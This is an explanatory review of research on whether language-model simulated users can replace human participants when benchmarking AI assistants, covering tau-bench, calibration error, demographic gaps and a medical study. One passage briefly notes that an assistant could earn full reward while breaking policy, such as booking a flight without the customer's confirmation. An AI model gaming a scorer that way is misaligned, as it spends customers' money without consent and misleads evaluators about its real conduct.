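# Can language models stand in for humans when evaluating AI assistants?

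## What is a simulated user, and what would make one a valid substitute?

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person in a conversation with an AI assistant being tested. The language model writes all the user's messages, the assistant responds, and a scoring procedure then measures how well the assistant did. The assistant may also be able to use tools, for example to look up an order and refund it. Researchers call the language model, together with the prompt or training that makes it act as a user, the simulator.

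Developers use such tests because conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect. The scores are useful only if they predict how the assistant would do with people. That is open to doubt, because Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator with people and found gaps between the two.

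### Why test over several turns, and why without people

Many benchmarks give the assistant one complete request and grade the result, but customers rarely provide all the details at once. Somebody who wants to change a flight may leave out the booking number, ask for something the airline's rules forbid, and settle for a different plan after hearing the price. The assistant has to ask questions, look things up, refuse some requests, and get permission before it spends the customer's money. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* (short for "tool-agent-user") to test how assistants handle such conversations, and it has become the main benchmark for research on simulated users.

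A fixed script cannot play the customer in such a test, because each message has to respond to what the assistant has just written. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) compares the alternatives. Studies with recruited people capture real interaction best, but they cost a lot and researchers cannot repeat them exactly. Observing the customers of a live system shows how useful it is, but the researcher cannot control who uses it. A researcher can control simulated users and repeat the experiment.

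Simulated users save a lot of money and time. With 2024 models, Yao and colleagues paid about $0.61 per retail conversation, including $0.23 for the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues expected their human participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks, or nine to ten minutes per conversation. That pace would be tolerable for one conversation per task, but Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks at least 40 times with a single assistant to find badly written ones. At the human pace, those 4,600 conversations would take roughly 700 hours.

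Repeated runs also measure an assistant's consistency, which matters to a company that serves the same request thousands of times. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark averages this estimate over tasks. An assistant that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 75% for k = 1 but only 15/28, or 54%, for k = 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best assistant in the 2024 tests, succeeded in about 61% of single retail conversations, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Consistency is harder to measure with human participants, because someone who has already made the same complaint seven times is no longer new to the task.

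The customer's situation stays the same between runs, but the simulator samples its wording at random, so one customer phrases the same request in many ways. Newer benchmarks keep this arrangement. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, pairs a simulated customer with a tool-using assistant across a range of service domains, with no human intervention during the test.

### One conversation, step by step

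τ-bench has a retail half and an airline half. The airline half consists of a database with 500 invented customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations; 13 tools, six of which change the database; a policy document with the airline's rules; and 50 tasks. Each task has a written instruction for the simulator and an answer key. The assistant sees neither.

Yao and colleagues print one successful airline conversation in full. The instruction tells the simulator to be a customer, Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight, will accept one stop, and wants the cheapest option. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She would like to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline takes only one, she prefers to use the larger and put the rest on a particular card. The instruction also tells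 the simulator to react to the assistant and volunteer nothing.

The simulator's first message asks for a flight from New York to Seattle and gives no date. The assistant, GPT-4o with the policy in its prompt, asks for a user ID and then for the trip type, date, cabin, passengers and insurance. The simulator replies with a numbered list of five answers. The assistant looks up the customer's profile, searches for direct flights and finds two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The simulator mentions the 11 a.m. limit only after the assistant offers these flights. A second search finds two one-stop routes that leave late enough, at $255 and $261, and the simulator picks the cheaper one.

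The policy requires the assistant to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The assistant lists them, and the simulator approves and asks to use both certificates. The airline accepts only one per reservation, so the assistant proposes the $250 certificate plus $5 on the card, gets a second yes, and calls the booking tool. The simulator then sends a marker that ends the conversation.

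A program scores the conversation by comparing the final database with the one that the answer key produces, which here contains one new reservation with the right flights, passenger, payments, bags and insurance. If the task also requires the assistant to supply information, the program searches the assistant's messages for the required text. In a retail task where the customer wants to know how much two choices would save, the messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so a conversation passes only if it passes both checks, as Mia Li's did.

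The conversation passed partly by luck. The simulator never mentioned the three bags, and the assistant never asked. The assistant filled in three because a gold member flying economy can check three for free, which was also the number in the hidden instruction. If the instruction had given Mia Li two bags, the same conversation would have failed unless the simulator had objected to the summary.

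In another printed conversation, the simulator accepts the wrong lamp without objecting. It plays a retail customer who wants to exchange a desk lamp of medium brightness for a dimmer one, preferably with an AC adapter. The assistant lists two lamps with AC adapters, one of medium and one of low brightness. The simulator chooses the medium one and confirms the exchange, so the conversation is scored as a failure. Yao and colleagues count this as the assistant's mistake, though they also list the simulator's failure to check the lamp among the limits of their method. They add that real customers differ in skill too, and that an assistant should cope with all of them. That reply is fair only if people would accept the wrong lamp about as often as the simulator does, and the benchmark includes no human conversations to test this.

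An assistant could also earn the reward while breaking the policy, for example by booking Mia Li's flight without asking for confirmation. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed retail conversations by hand and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions and 36 to the assistant. They also rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one correct outcome, which makes automatic scoring possible. The rewriting also gives every simulated customer a settled preference on each point that matters, which many real customers probably lack. A successor, τ²-bench, adds technical-support tasks in which the user can operate tools as well as talk, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

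### Two jobs and two kinds of simulator

In τ-bench the simulator only writes messages, but Zhou and colleagues point out that simulators in other tests also evaluate the assistant. To study both roles, they had people and language models fill in the same questionnaire after τ-bench conversations. One question was whether the task had succeeded, with a separate answer for requests the policy ruled out. The others covered efficiency, the number of questions the assistant asked, the effort of answering them, how human the assistant seemed, how the conversation flowed, and whether the user would come back. A database check measures none of these six. Each role needs its own evidence, since a model could write convincing complaints and then rate the assistant generously.

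Simulators also differ in how developers build them. A role-playing simulator is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user, like the GPT-4 model that played Mia Li. It needs no extra training, and it tends to follow detailed instructions because its developers trained it to do so. They also trained it to be clear and helpful, so it may make an unusually clear and helpful customer. A fine-tuned simulator has been trained further on real people's messages, so that it continues a conversation from the user's side. It may sound more like a person, but that training doesn't guarantee that it will follow an instruction about two travel certificates. Role-playing simulators are far more common. Of the 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared, 27 were general-purpose models and four were specialised ones, such as UserLM-8B, fine-tuned for user simulation or for human-like behaviour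 more broadly.

User simulation is much older than either kind. Engineers of spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone services, wanted their systems to learn good strategies by trial and error. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that the space of possible dialogue states and strategies is too vast to explore without automatic simulation. Balog and Zhai trace how the methods developed. A statistical model from 1997 chose the user's next move based only on the system's last move, using probabilities calculated from annotated dialogues. It had no goal, and its dialogues were unrealistic. The "agenda-based" simulator of 2007 combined statistics with explicit rules. It had a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and took each move from the top of a stack of pending ones, such as stating the area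 or asking for the phone number. Neural networks that learned from recorded dialogues followed, and then large language models, which write fluently but which researchers can steer only indirectly. Doubts about validity are just as old. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, complained that researchers rarely tested the learned strategies on real users. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, complained that few of the proposed user models had been tested quantitatively against real data.

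### Four claims a simulator might support

Whether a simulator is valid depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes them and builds a framework for AI evaluation on the same idea. Evaluators using it check whether the evidence supports a particular claim, and they need more evidence the further the claim lies from what the test measured. One of the paper's examples is τ-bench. An AI developer has presented τ-bench scores as a proxy for "agentic tool use", a much broader ability than serving scripted shoppers and airline passengers.

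For simulated users it helps to separate four claims, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. The simulator exposes some faults in an assistant.
2. It ranks several assistants in the order that people would produce (rank agreement).
3. It predicts an assistant's success rate with people (outcome calibration).
4. It behaves like people (behavioural likeness).

The first claim needs little support. In one τ-bench conversation, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The retail policy includes a warning that the exchange tool works only once per order, but the assistant exchanges the keyboard first and then cannot exchange the thermostat. This is a real fault even if no customer ever wrote quite like the simulator. A developer only has to read the transcript and judge that a person could have sent those messages. But finding faults this way doesn't show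 how often people would run into them, or which other faults only people would bring out.

The second and third claims concern success with people, which researchers can observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues call something directly observable like this a criterion. Supporting these claims requires criterion validity, which means that the test's scores predict the criterion or agree with it. To check this, researchers have to run the same assistants on the same tasks with people. The fourth claim is harder to establish because "behaving like people" is what the framework calls a construct, an abstract quality that no single measurement captures. Researchers can measure message length, vagueness and readiness to object. Construct validity depends on whether such measures together cover what matters in human behaviour, agree with other measures of human likeness, and distinguish human likeness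 from other qualities, such as fluent writing.

Two further forms of validity apply to all four claims. Content validity depends on whether the tasks and customers cover the relevant cases. External validity depends on whether a finding holds in other settings, such as whether a result from online shopping also holds for medical advice. The fifth form in the framework, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the scores, for example when a developer trains an assistant to do well on the test.

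Researchers can, at least in principle, compare simulated users with a gold standard, because real people can do the same tasks. Many other AI evaluations lack such a standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same framework to tests for loss of control, but leaves out criterion validity because no gold standard exists for them.

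A simulator can support one claim and fail another. Take three assistants and two simulators, with invented success rates:

| Assistant | With people | With simulator X | With simulator Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 85% | 53% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| C | 40% | 65% | 42% |

Simulator X overestimates every assistant's success rate by 25 points but ranks the assistants correctly. Simulator Y is off by only five points on average but wrongly ranks B above A. X is more useful for choosing between A and B, and Y is more useful for judging whether A will satisfy at least 80% of customers, so the four claims are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. A simulator that predicted success rates perfectly would also rank assistants perfectly, but one that predicts them fairly well can still misorder assistants whose rates are close.

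Matching success rates do not show that simulated users behave like people, either. Suppose real customers often forget to mention details, which lowers an assistant's success rate, and often correct its mistakes, which raises it. A simulator that does neither could still produce the right success rate because the two errors cancel out. But if the assistant were replaced with one that makes fewer mistakes but is bad at asking for missing details, it would do very well with the simulator, which leaves nothing out, and struggle with real customers. Similar behaviour in most respects does not guarantee similar success rates either. Simulated users might match people in politeness, message length and number of questions, but differ in whether they supply an order number that the task depends on.

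Even the human standard has a weakness. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific read τ-bench's instructions and played the customers described there, such as a traveller flying one way from New York to Seattle. The participants did not actually need what they asked for and had no money at stake. A simulator that matched them perfectly would have matched people acting out a script, and extending the result to real customers would take further evidence.

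## Do assistants succeed as often with simulated users as with people?

Assistants usually succeed somewhat more often with simulated users than with people. On τ-bench, the assistant's success rate was about five percentage points lower with people in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, and up to 14 points lower in the study by Zhou and colleagues, depending on the simulator. The errors were larger than these averages on some tasks and for some groups of people, and a medical study found wider gaps than either τ-bench study. But the simulated and human figures both have weaknesses, and part of the reported error is probably due to chance.

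### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues wanted tasks of every difficulty, but τ-bench has no difficulty labels. They made their own by running each retail task five times, with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the simulated user, and counting the successes. They then picked three tasks at each of the six levels, from zero successes to five, for a total of 18.

They then edited the instructions to remove anything that told the user how to behave. They changed "You are Yusuf Rossi" to "You are User b63" and cut a phrase calling the customer detail-oriented. Every conversation began with the same greeting and an email address, which the assistant could use to look up the account.

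Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each did four tasks in a chat window, two from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones. The researchers told them to complete every request, not make anything up, and otherwise talk as they normally would. The researchers aimed to recruit 40 people for each of nine groups, six of which were American, and came close in all but one. GPT-4o was the assistant in every conversation, and τ-bench's usual program did the scoring.

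The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% of the time with simulated users. The 50% follows from how the researchers chose the tasks, with three at each simulated-user success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The 4.8-point difference is small and comes from only 18 tasks. Since the gap at some difficulty levels was 20 or 30 points, a different choice of tasks could easily have erased the average difference or doubled it.

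### Errors that cancel out

A simulator can get the average right and still be wrong about every task. To catch this, Seshadri and colleagues adapted expected calibration error (ECE), which machine-learning researchers normally use to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They sort the tasks into groups by difficulty. For each group i they take the success rate with people, hᵢ, and the success rate with simulated users, sᵢ, and ignore which of the two is higher. They then average the gaps, weighting each by wᵢ, the group's share of the human conversations:

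ECE = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. On the hard ones, the assistant succeeds 10% of the time with simulated users and 30% with people. On the easy ones, it succeeds 90% of the time with simulated users and 70% with people. It averages 50% with both simulated users and people, but the ECE is ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points.

The results were similar for the American participants, with an ECE of 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The six levels have roughly equal weight because the researchers assigned tasks at random within the harder and easier halves. The hardest level therefore adds about 30.8 / 6 = 5.1 points to the ECE, and the 60% level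 adds about 21 / 6 = 3.5.

Together, an ECE of 15.1 and an average difference of 4.8 mean that the simulator's overestimates add up to about ten points and its underestimates to about five. The hardest level accounts for all five points of underestimation. So the simulator underestimated success on the tasks it had always failed, and its estimates were about right or too high at every other level.

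### How much of the gap is chance?

If the assistant's measured success rate on a task is 0% with simulated users, its rate with people can only be the same or higher, and the reverse holds at 100%. This matters because five runs give only a rough estimate of the simulated rate. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing all five runs. The 0% group probably includes some tasks like this, and the assistant would do better on them in a second set of runs no matter who played the user, an effect called regression to the mean.

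A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. It assumes that the tasks' true success rates with simulated users are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. On that assumption, tasks that failed all five runs would succeed in 14% of new runs on average, tasks that succeeded three times out of five would succeed in 57%, and tasks that succeeded all five times would succeed in 86%. Even a simulator that matched people perfectly would get an ECE of about nine points from this effect alone. Having just three tasks per level adds further noise and raises the expected figure to about 11 points, compared with the American result of 15.1.

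The gaps are largest on the hardest tasks and the 60% tasks. Regression to the mean would explain 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks and 3 of the 21 points on the 60% tasks. The remaining gaps of 17 and 18 points are large, but each is based on only three tasks. These estimates also assume that the true rates are spread evenly, which may not be the case.

Seshadri and colleagues report another result that fits this explanation. When they told the simulator to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different difficulty level. Under the same assumption of evenly spread rates, about 11 would move even with the original prompt, though they took the shift as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. A second set of simulated runs with the original prompt, used only for the comparison with people, would have separated the real gap from the noise.

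### All 165 tasks and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem. They used all 165 retail and airline tasks, so they didn't select any by their results. They defined a task's difficulty as the assistant's average success rate across all 31 simulators. Most or all of the simulators ran every task three times, so each average covers roughly 90 conversations instead of five. They sorted the tasks by this rate into five groups, with boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and weighted each group by its number of tasks.

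The assistant was GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. The 451 participants lived in the United States and were aged 18 to 80, and 89% gave English as their main language. They worked in three batches, each covering every task once, which produced 495 conversations.

GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the 27 general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Sampling error on the human figure is about four points either way, so chance cannot explain the 14-point difference. However, 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and the success rate with a typical simulator was closer to the rate with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher rates to simulated users who volunteer information and keep cooperating when the assistant makes mistakes.

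By contrast, GPT-5.2 did worse with all four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. That is plausible, since these simulators also scored low on overall likeness to people. A low success rate therefore does not show that a simulator is realistic. If a simulator fails to keep track of which order it is meant to return, the assistant will fail for a reason that may have little to do with real customers.

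The ECE results are more favourable to simulation. Zhou and colleagues first compared the batches of people with one another and got an average ECE of 0.081, or 8.1 points on the scale used above. Several simulators came close to that:

| Compared with people | ECE |
| --- | --- |
| Other people | 0.081 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.087 |
| GPT-4o | 0.096 |
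| Median of the 31 simulators | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.172 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.339 |

The best simulators differed from a batch of people barely more than two batches of people differed from each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of 31 simulators will look good partly by luck. A batch also has only 165 conversations, split over five groups, so two batches would differ noticeably by chance even if the people in them behaved identically. That noise could hide a real bias of several points in a simulator. The table also gives no reason to expect newer models to be better calibrated, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o.

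GPT-4o simulated users in both studies. Its ECE was 15.1 points with the Americans in the first study and 9.6 points in the second. The second study's less noisy sorting of tasks probably explains part of the improvement, but the assistant, the tasks and the participants changed too.

Assistants' success rates with more recent simulators still differ from their success rates with people. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, in which the assistant succeeded 61% of the time. They ran the same tasks with three simulators that had only the benchmark's standard prompt. The simulated success rate differed from the human rate by nine points with GPT-5.4 Mini, and by 21 points with both Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B.

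They also checked whether the same conversations succeeded, by pairing each human conversation with a simulated one on the same task. They scored the match with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to predicting successes and predicting failures. The three simulators scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match and a weighted coin that came up "success" 61% of the time would score about 0.50. So a single simulated conversation is almost no help in predicting whether a particular person will succeed at the same task. Two people given the same task would often get different results too, and without knowing how often, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the simulators.

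The gap depends heavily on which model plays the user. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), one GPT-5.5 assistant's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated user changed. That 15-point spread is slightly larger than the 14-point difference Zhou and colleagues found between people and the most favourable simulator.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026), by contrast, found similar pass rates with people and with simulated partners. It tests assistants that work with a partner who carries out actions in a simulated environment, and three people took the simulated partner's place on 36 tasks. For one assistant, the simulated partners agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. But three people and 36 tasks are too few to rule out a gap as small as the five points that Seshadri and colleagues found. The partner's job also differs from that of a τ-bench customer,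 who has to explain what they want. A partner who carries out actions may have less room to vary.

### Some people do worse than others

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of participants. In the United States they recruited people who identified themselves as white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. In the other three countries they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

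| Participants | Success rate | ECE (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
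| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success in a regression that adjusts for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and accounts for several conversations from the same person. The gap widened with age. Their odds were nearly twice as high among people aged 35 to 54 (p = 0.01) and about three and a half times as high among those aged 55 and over (p = 0.001). The last figure is uncertain because the study had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. The differences between countries were not significant (all p > 0.49).

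The differences in ECE call for more caution. Seshadri and colleagues report no significance test for them. Every group is compared with the same simulated results, so a group that succeeds less often than the simulated users will tend to have a higher ECE. The 8.6-point gap between 11.7 and 20.3 is therefore largely the difference in success rates, measured another way. ECE also counts chance differences in either direction as error, so it rises as groups get smaller, and a figure from 40 people isn't comparable with one from 120.

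Even so, the simulator clearly fits speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English. Standard American English speakers succeeded almost exactly as often as simulated users, and their ECE of 11.7 points is about what a perfect simulator might have scored with so few tasks and runs. For African American Vernacular English speakers, the success rate was more than ten points lower than in simulation, and the ECE was well above that level. No single simulated success rate can be right for both groups, so adjusting the simulator to match the average American participant would make it underestimate success for the first group and overestimate it for the second.

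The study doesn't show why the groups differ. Race and dialect coincide in it, so their effects can't be separated. The two groups' messages averaged nearly the same length and used polite phrases about equally often. The assistant may have misunderstood particular wordings, or the groups may have differed in something the regression left out, such as time spent on each task. Giving the simulator a dialect would help fix the problem only if the wording is the cause.

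### People, chatbots and medical decisions

The largest comparison of this kind comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and lifestyle. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice.

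Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the four doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 answers.

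Bean and colleagues then gave the scenarios directly to the three models. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to consult one of the models before answering. They ran ten of these simulated conversations for each scenario and model, 300 in total. They had registered their plan for the human experiment in advance and added these two tests later.

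| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with chatbots did worse than the simulated patients, by at least 26 points on naming relevant conditions and 13 points on choosing the right course of action. They also did no better than the control group, which had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13) and chose the right course of action about as often.

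A simulated patient was a better stand-in than the model alone, at least for naming conditions, but it still didn't reproduce most of the difficulty people had. One likely reason is that the user gives the final answer in this test. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations with people, depending on the model, yet no more than about a third of people's answers included one. People had to pick it out from suggestions of which only 34% were right. GPT-4o, as the simulated patient, can do that more easily, since telling it to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training. The same problem could arise in any test where a simulated user has to judge advice, for example on law or personal finance. It matters less in τ-bench, where the customer mostly has to state requests and choose between products.

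The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong. People given the same scenario and chatbot varied much more.

The simulation also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted lines predicting people's accuracy on each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored ten points higher on average. For choosing the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each line was fitted to ten scenarios, and noise in the simulated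 scores pulls the slopes towards zero, but all six confidence intervals exclude 1.

The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may help people more. The study also tested only one simulator with one prompt, so a better simulated patient might produce results closer to those with people. It does show that we can't assume a simulator that seems adequate for customer service will work for medical advice.

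### The limits of the human baseline

The people in all three studies were paid to act out a situation, which could raise or lower success rates. They had to read and remember somebody else's details, and may misread an instruction about a water bottle when its real owner would know what they wanted. But participants may also be less indecisive than many real customers, because their instructions say what to ask for. One task used by Seshadri and colleagues describes a customer whose credit card can't cover an order. The customer's options, from most to least preferred, are to split the payment, cancel the most expensive item, switch everything to cheaper versions, or cancel the whole order. Few real customers would arrive with such a plan, so an assistant would have to help them form one.

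τ-bench also counts a change of mind as a failure. In another task the customer must choose the most expensive skateboard "because you believe price is quality". A participant who picked a cheaper one might be perfectly satisfied, but the final database would be wrong. In real life nobody would call that a failure. Bean and colleagues point to a further difference in medicine, where their participants felt none of the urgency or stress of actually being ill.

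The instructions may also favour simulated users. Yao and colleagues tested them in simulated runs, so they probably rewrote any that confused the simulator but could have missed those that confuse only people. This may explain some of the gap between people and simulators, and that part would disappear if the customers had requests of their own.

Zhou and colleagues also filtered their human conversations, keeping only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort, avoided inventing facts and answered the survey responsibly. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand and found that 34 of the 36 GPT-5 had accepted were acceptable, but that it had also rejected six good ones. Some filtering is necessary because paid participants may rush. But a filter like this may also remove people who were honestly confused, and assistants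 have to deal with such people too. The success rate of 63.6% could therefore be too high, and the true gap wider than the one reported.

In the two τ-bench studies, Zhou and colleagues covered all the tasks, but with only three people each, so the human success rate on any one task can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Seshadri and colleagues had about 50 American conversations per task, enough for a fair estimate of each task's success rate, but covered just 18 tasks. The first design is better for estimating an overall success rate, and the second for finding out whether a particular task is harder for people. Both studies tested only one assistant with people, so neither shows whether a simulator that overestimates one assistant's success rate by ten points would overestimate another's by the same amount.

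Finally, some τ-bench tasks are faulty. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how assistants recover from errors in conversation, reports noisy annotations in the benchmark, so it uses a hand-picked subset that leaves out tasks with no answer key and tasks whose success depends on finding certain text in the assistant's messages. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also judged 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program gave a reward of 0 to be successful.

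Zhou and colleagues reply that people and simulators faced the same tasks, so such faults affect both sides of the comparison. The faults therefore distort the comparison less than the success rates themselves, but they can still distort it. If a task's answer key is wrong, for example, the assistant will fail with everyone, and the task will hide any gap between people and simulated users.

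## Do simulated users leave things vague and unsaid, as people do?

Simulated users generally leave less unsaid than people do. They write longer, more polite messages and tend to supply details sooner. How much they differ from people varies between models, and they differ more in wording than in the information they give. These differences can inflate assistants' scores, because most assistants do worse when a request is incomplete or arrives in pieces. Researchers have not established whether simulated users leave out the same details as people.

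### Why people leave things out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent responses are possible. A customer who writes only "I want to return the lamp" has underspecified the request if the order contains two lamps.

People leave details out of their requests partly to save effort. Typing takes time, and they may have to search old emails for an order number, so it is often easier to send a few words and let the assistant ask for the rest. People also leave things out because they don't yet know everything they want. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may not realize they care about the departure time until the assistant offers a flight at 1 a.m.

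Neither reason applies to a role-playing simulator in τ-bench. Its prompt already contains every detail and preference, writing an extra sentence takes no effort, and its training favours clear, complete text. It is easiest for the simulator to turn the instruction into a tidy request and send most of it in the first messages, which is called front-loading. A more detailed description of the user doesn't remove the problem. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that a simulator with a user profile has a record of what the user knows at the start, but no way to update it during the conversation.

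Simulated users tend to front-load details, but they don't always. Mia Li's instruction was to volunteer nothing, and the simulator's first message left out the date.

### Wording, hedging and information in τ-bench

Zhou and colleagues counted several features of the messages in their τ-bench conversations. The differences between people and GPT-4o were large:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
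| --- | --- | --- |
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty, for example with "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |

GPT-5-mini, a newer model, showed a similar style. On 50 of the tasks, it used polite words in 44% of its messages, compared with 11% for people, and dashes in 59%, compared with 1.7%. A separate classifier rated 70% of its messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

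The participants had the same complete written instructions as the simulators from the start, but they still wrote far more very short messages. Complete instructions therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The effort of typing and the models' training probably explain much of the rest.

A customer can hedge without being vague, for example by writing "I think I might want to return this" and still giving the item, the order number and the reason. So although GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, it didn't necessarily leave more out. In one conversation about exchanging a luggage set, it wrote that it was crossing its fingers and wondered whether it was "cursed with bad luck". τ-bench's instructions sometimes describe a customer's personality, so GPT-4o may have been exaggerating the one it was given. Models also differ a lot in how often they hedge. GPT-5-mini expressed uncertainty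 about as often as people did on the 50 tasks (7% and 6%). The fine-tuned simulator UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0% of its messages, and used words of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6%, against 1.0% for people.

The evidence on how much information simulated users give is less clear. UserLM-8B's messages contained an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as email addresses and order numbers, while people's contained 2.6. A program counted these by matching text patterns. An average of 2.6 is surprisingly high for people who often wrote three words or fewer, so the program may have counted some ordinary words. UserLM-8B probably did give more identifiers than people, but the exact numbers may be off.

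Zhou and colleagues measure front-loading as the share of a user's words that fall in their first two messages. On the 50 tasks, it was 32% for people and 43% for GPT-5-mini. But this share also depends on the length of the conversation. A user who spreads their words evenly scores 25% over eight messages and 67% over three. Some of the 11-point gap may therefore come from shorter conversations with simulated users rather than from details being given earlier.

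Zhou and colleagues also combined their measures into similarity scores, on which 100 means the averages match those of people. GPT-4o scored 84 for its pattern of information (how much it told the assistant) but only 32 for its style of communication. Groups of people compared with one another scored 98 and 87.

### One return, written both ways

Zhou and colleagues show one retail task in which a person and GPT-4o each played Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. Their opening messages were almost the same. The person wrote, "I need to return the air purifier I bought recently," and added that it didn't work as well as they would like. GPT-4o greeted the assistant, asked to return an air purifier and said it wasn't working well. Neither message included a name or an order number.

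The assistant then asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273," and said it didn't remember the order number. The assistant found GPT-4o's order immediately, but it failed to identify the person and asked again. The person tried a user ID with the ZIP code, and later wrote "I am not sure" when the assistant asked which order it was. In one final message, GPT-4o confirmed the item and the order number, asked for a refund through PayPal and thanked the assistant. GPT-4o needed three messages in all, and the person needed eight.

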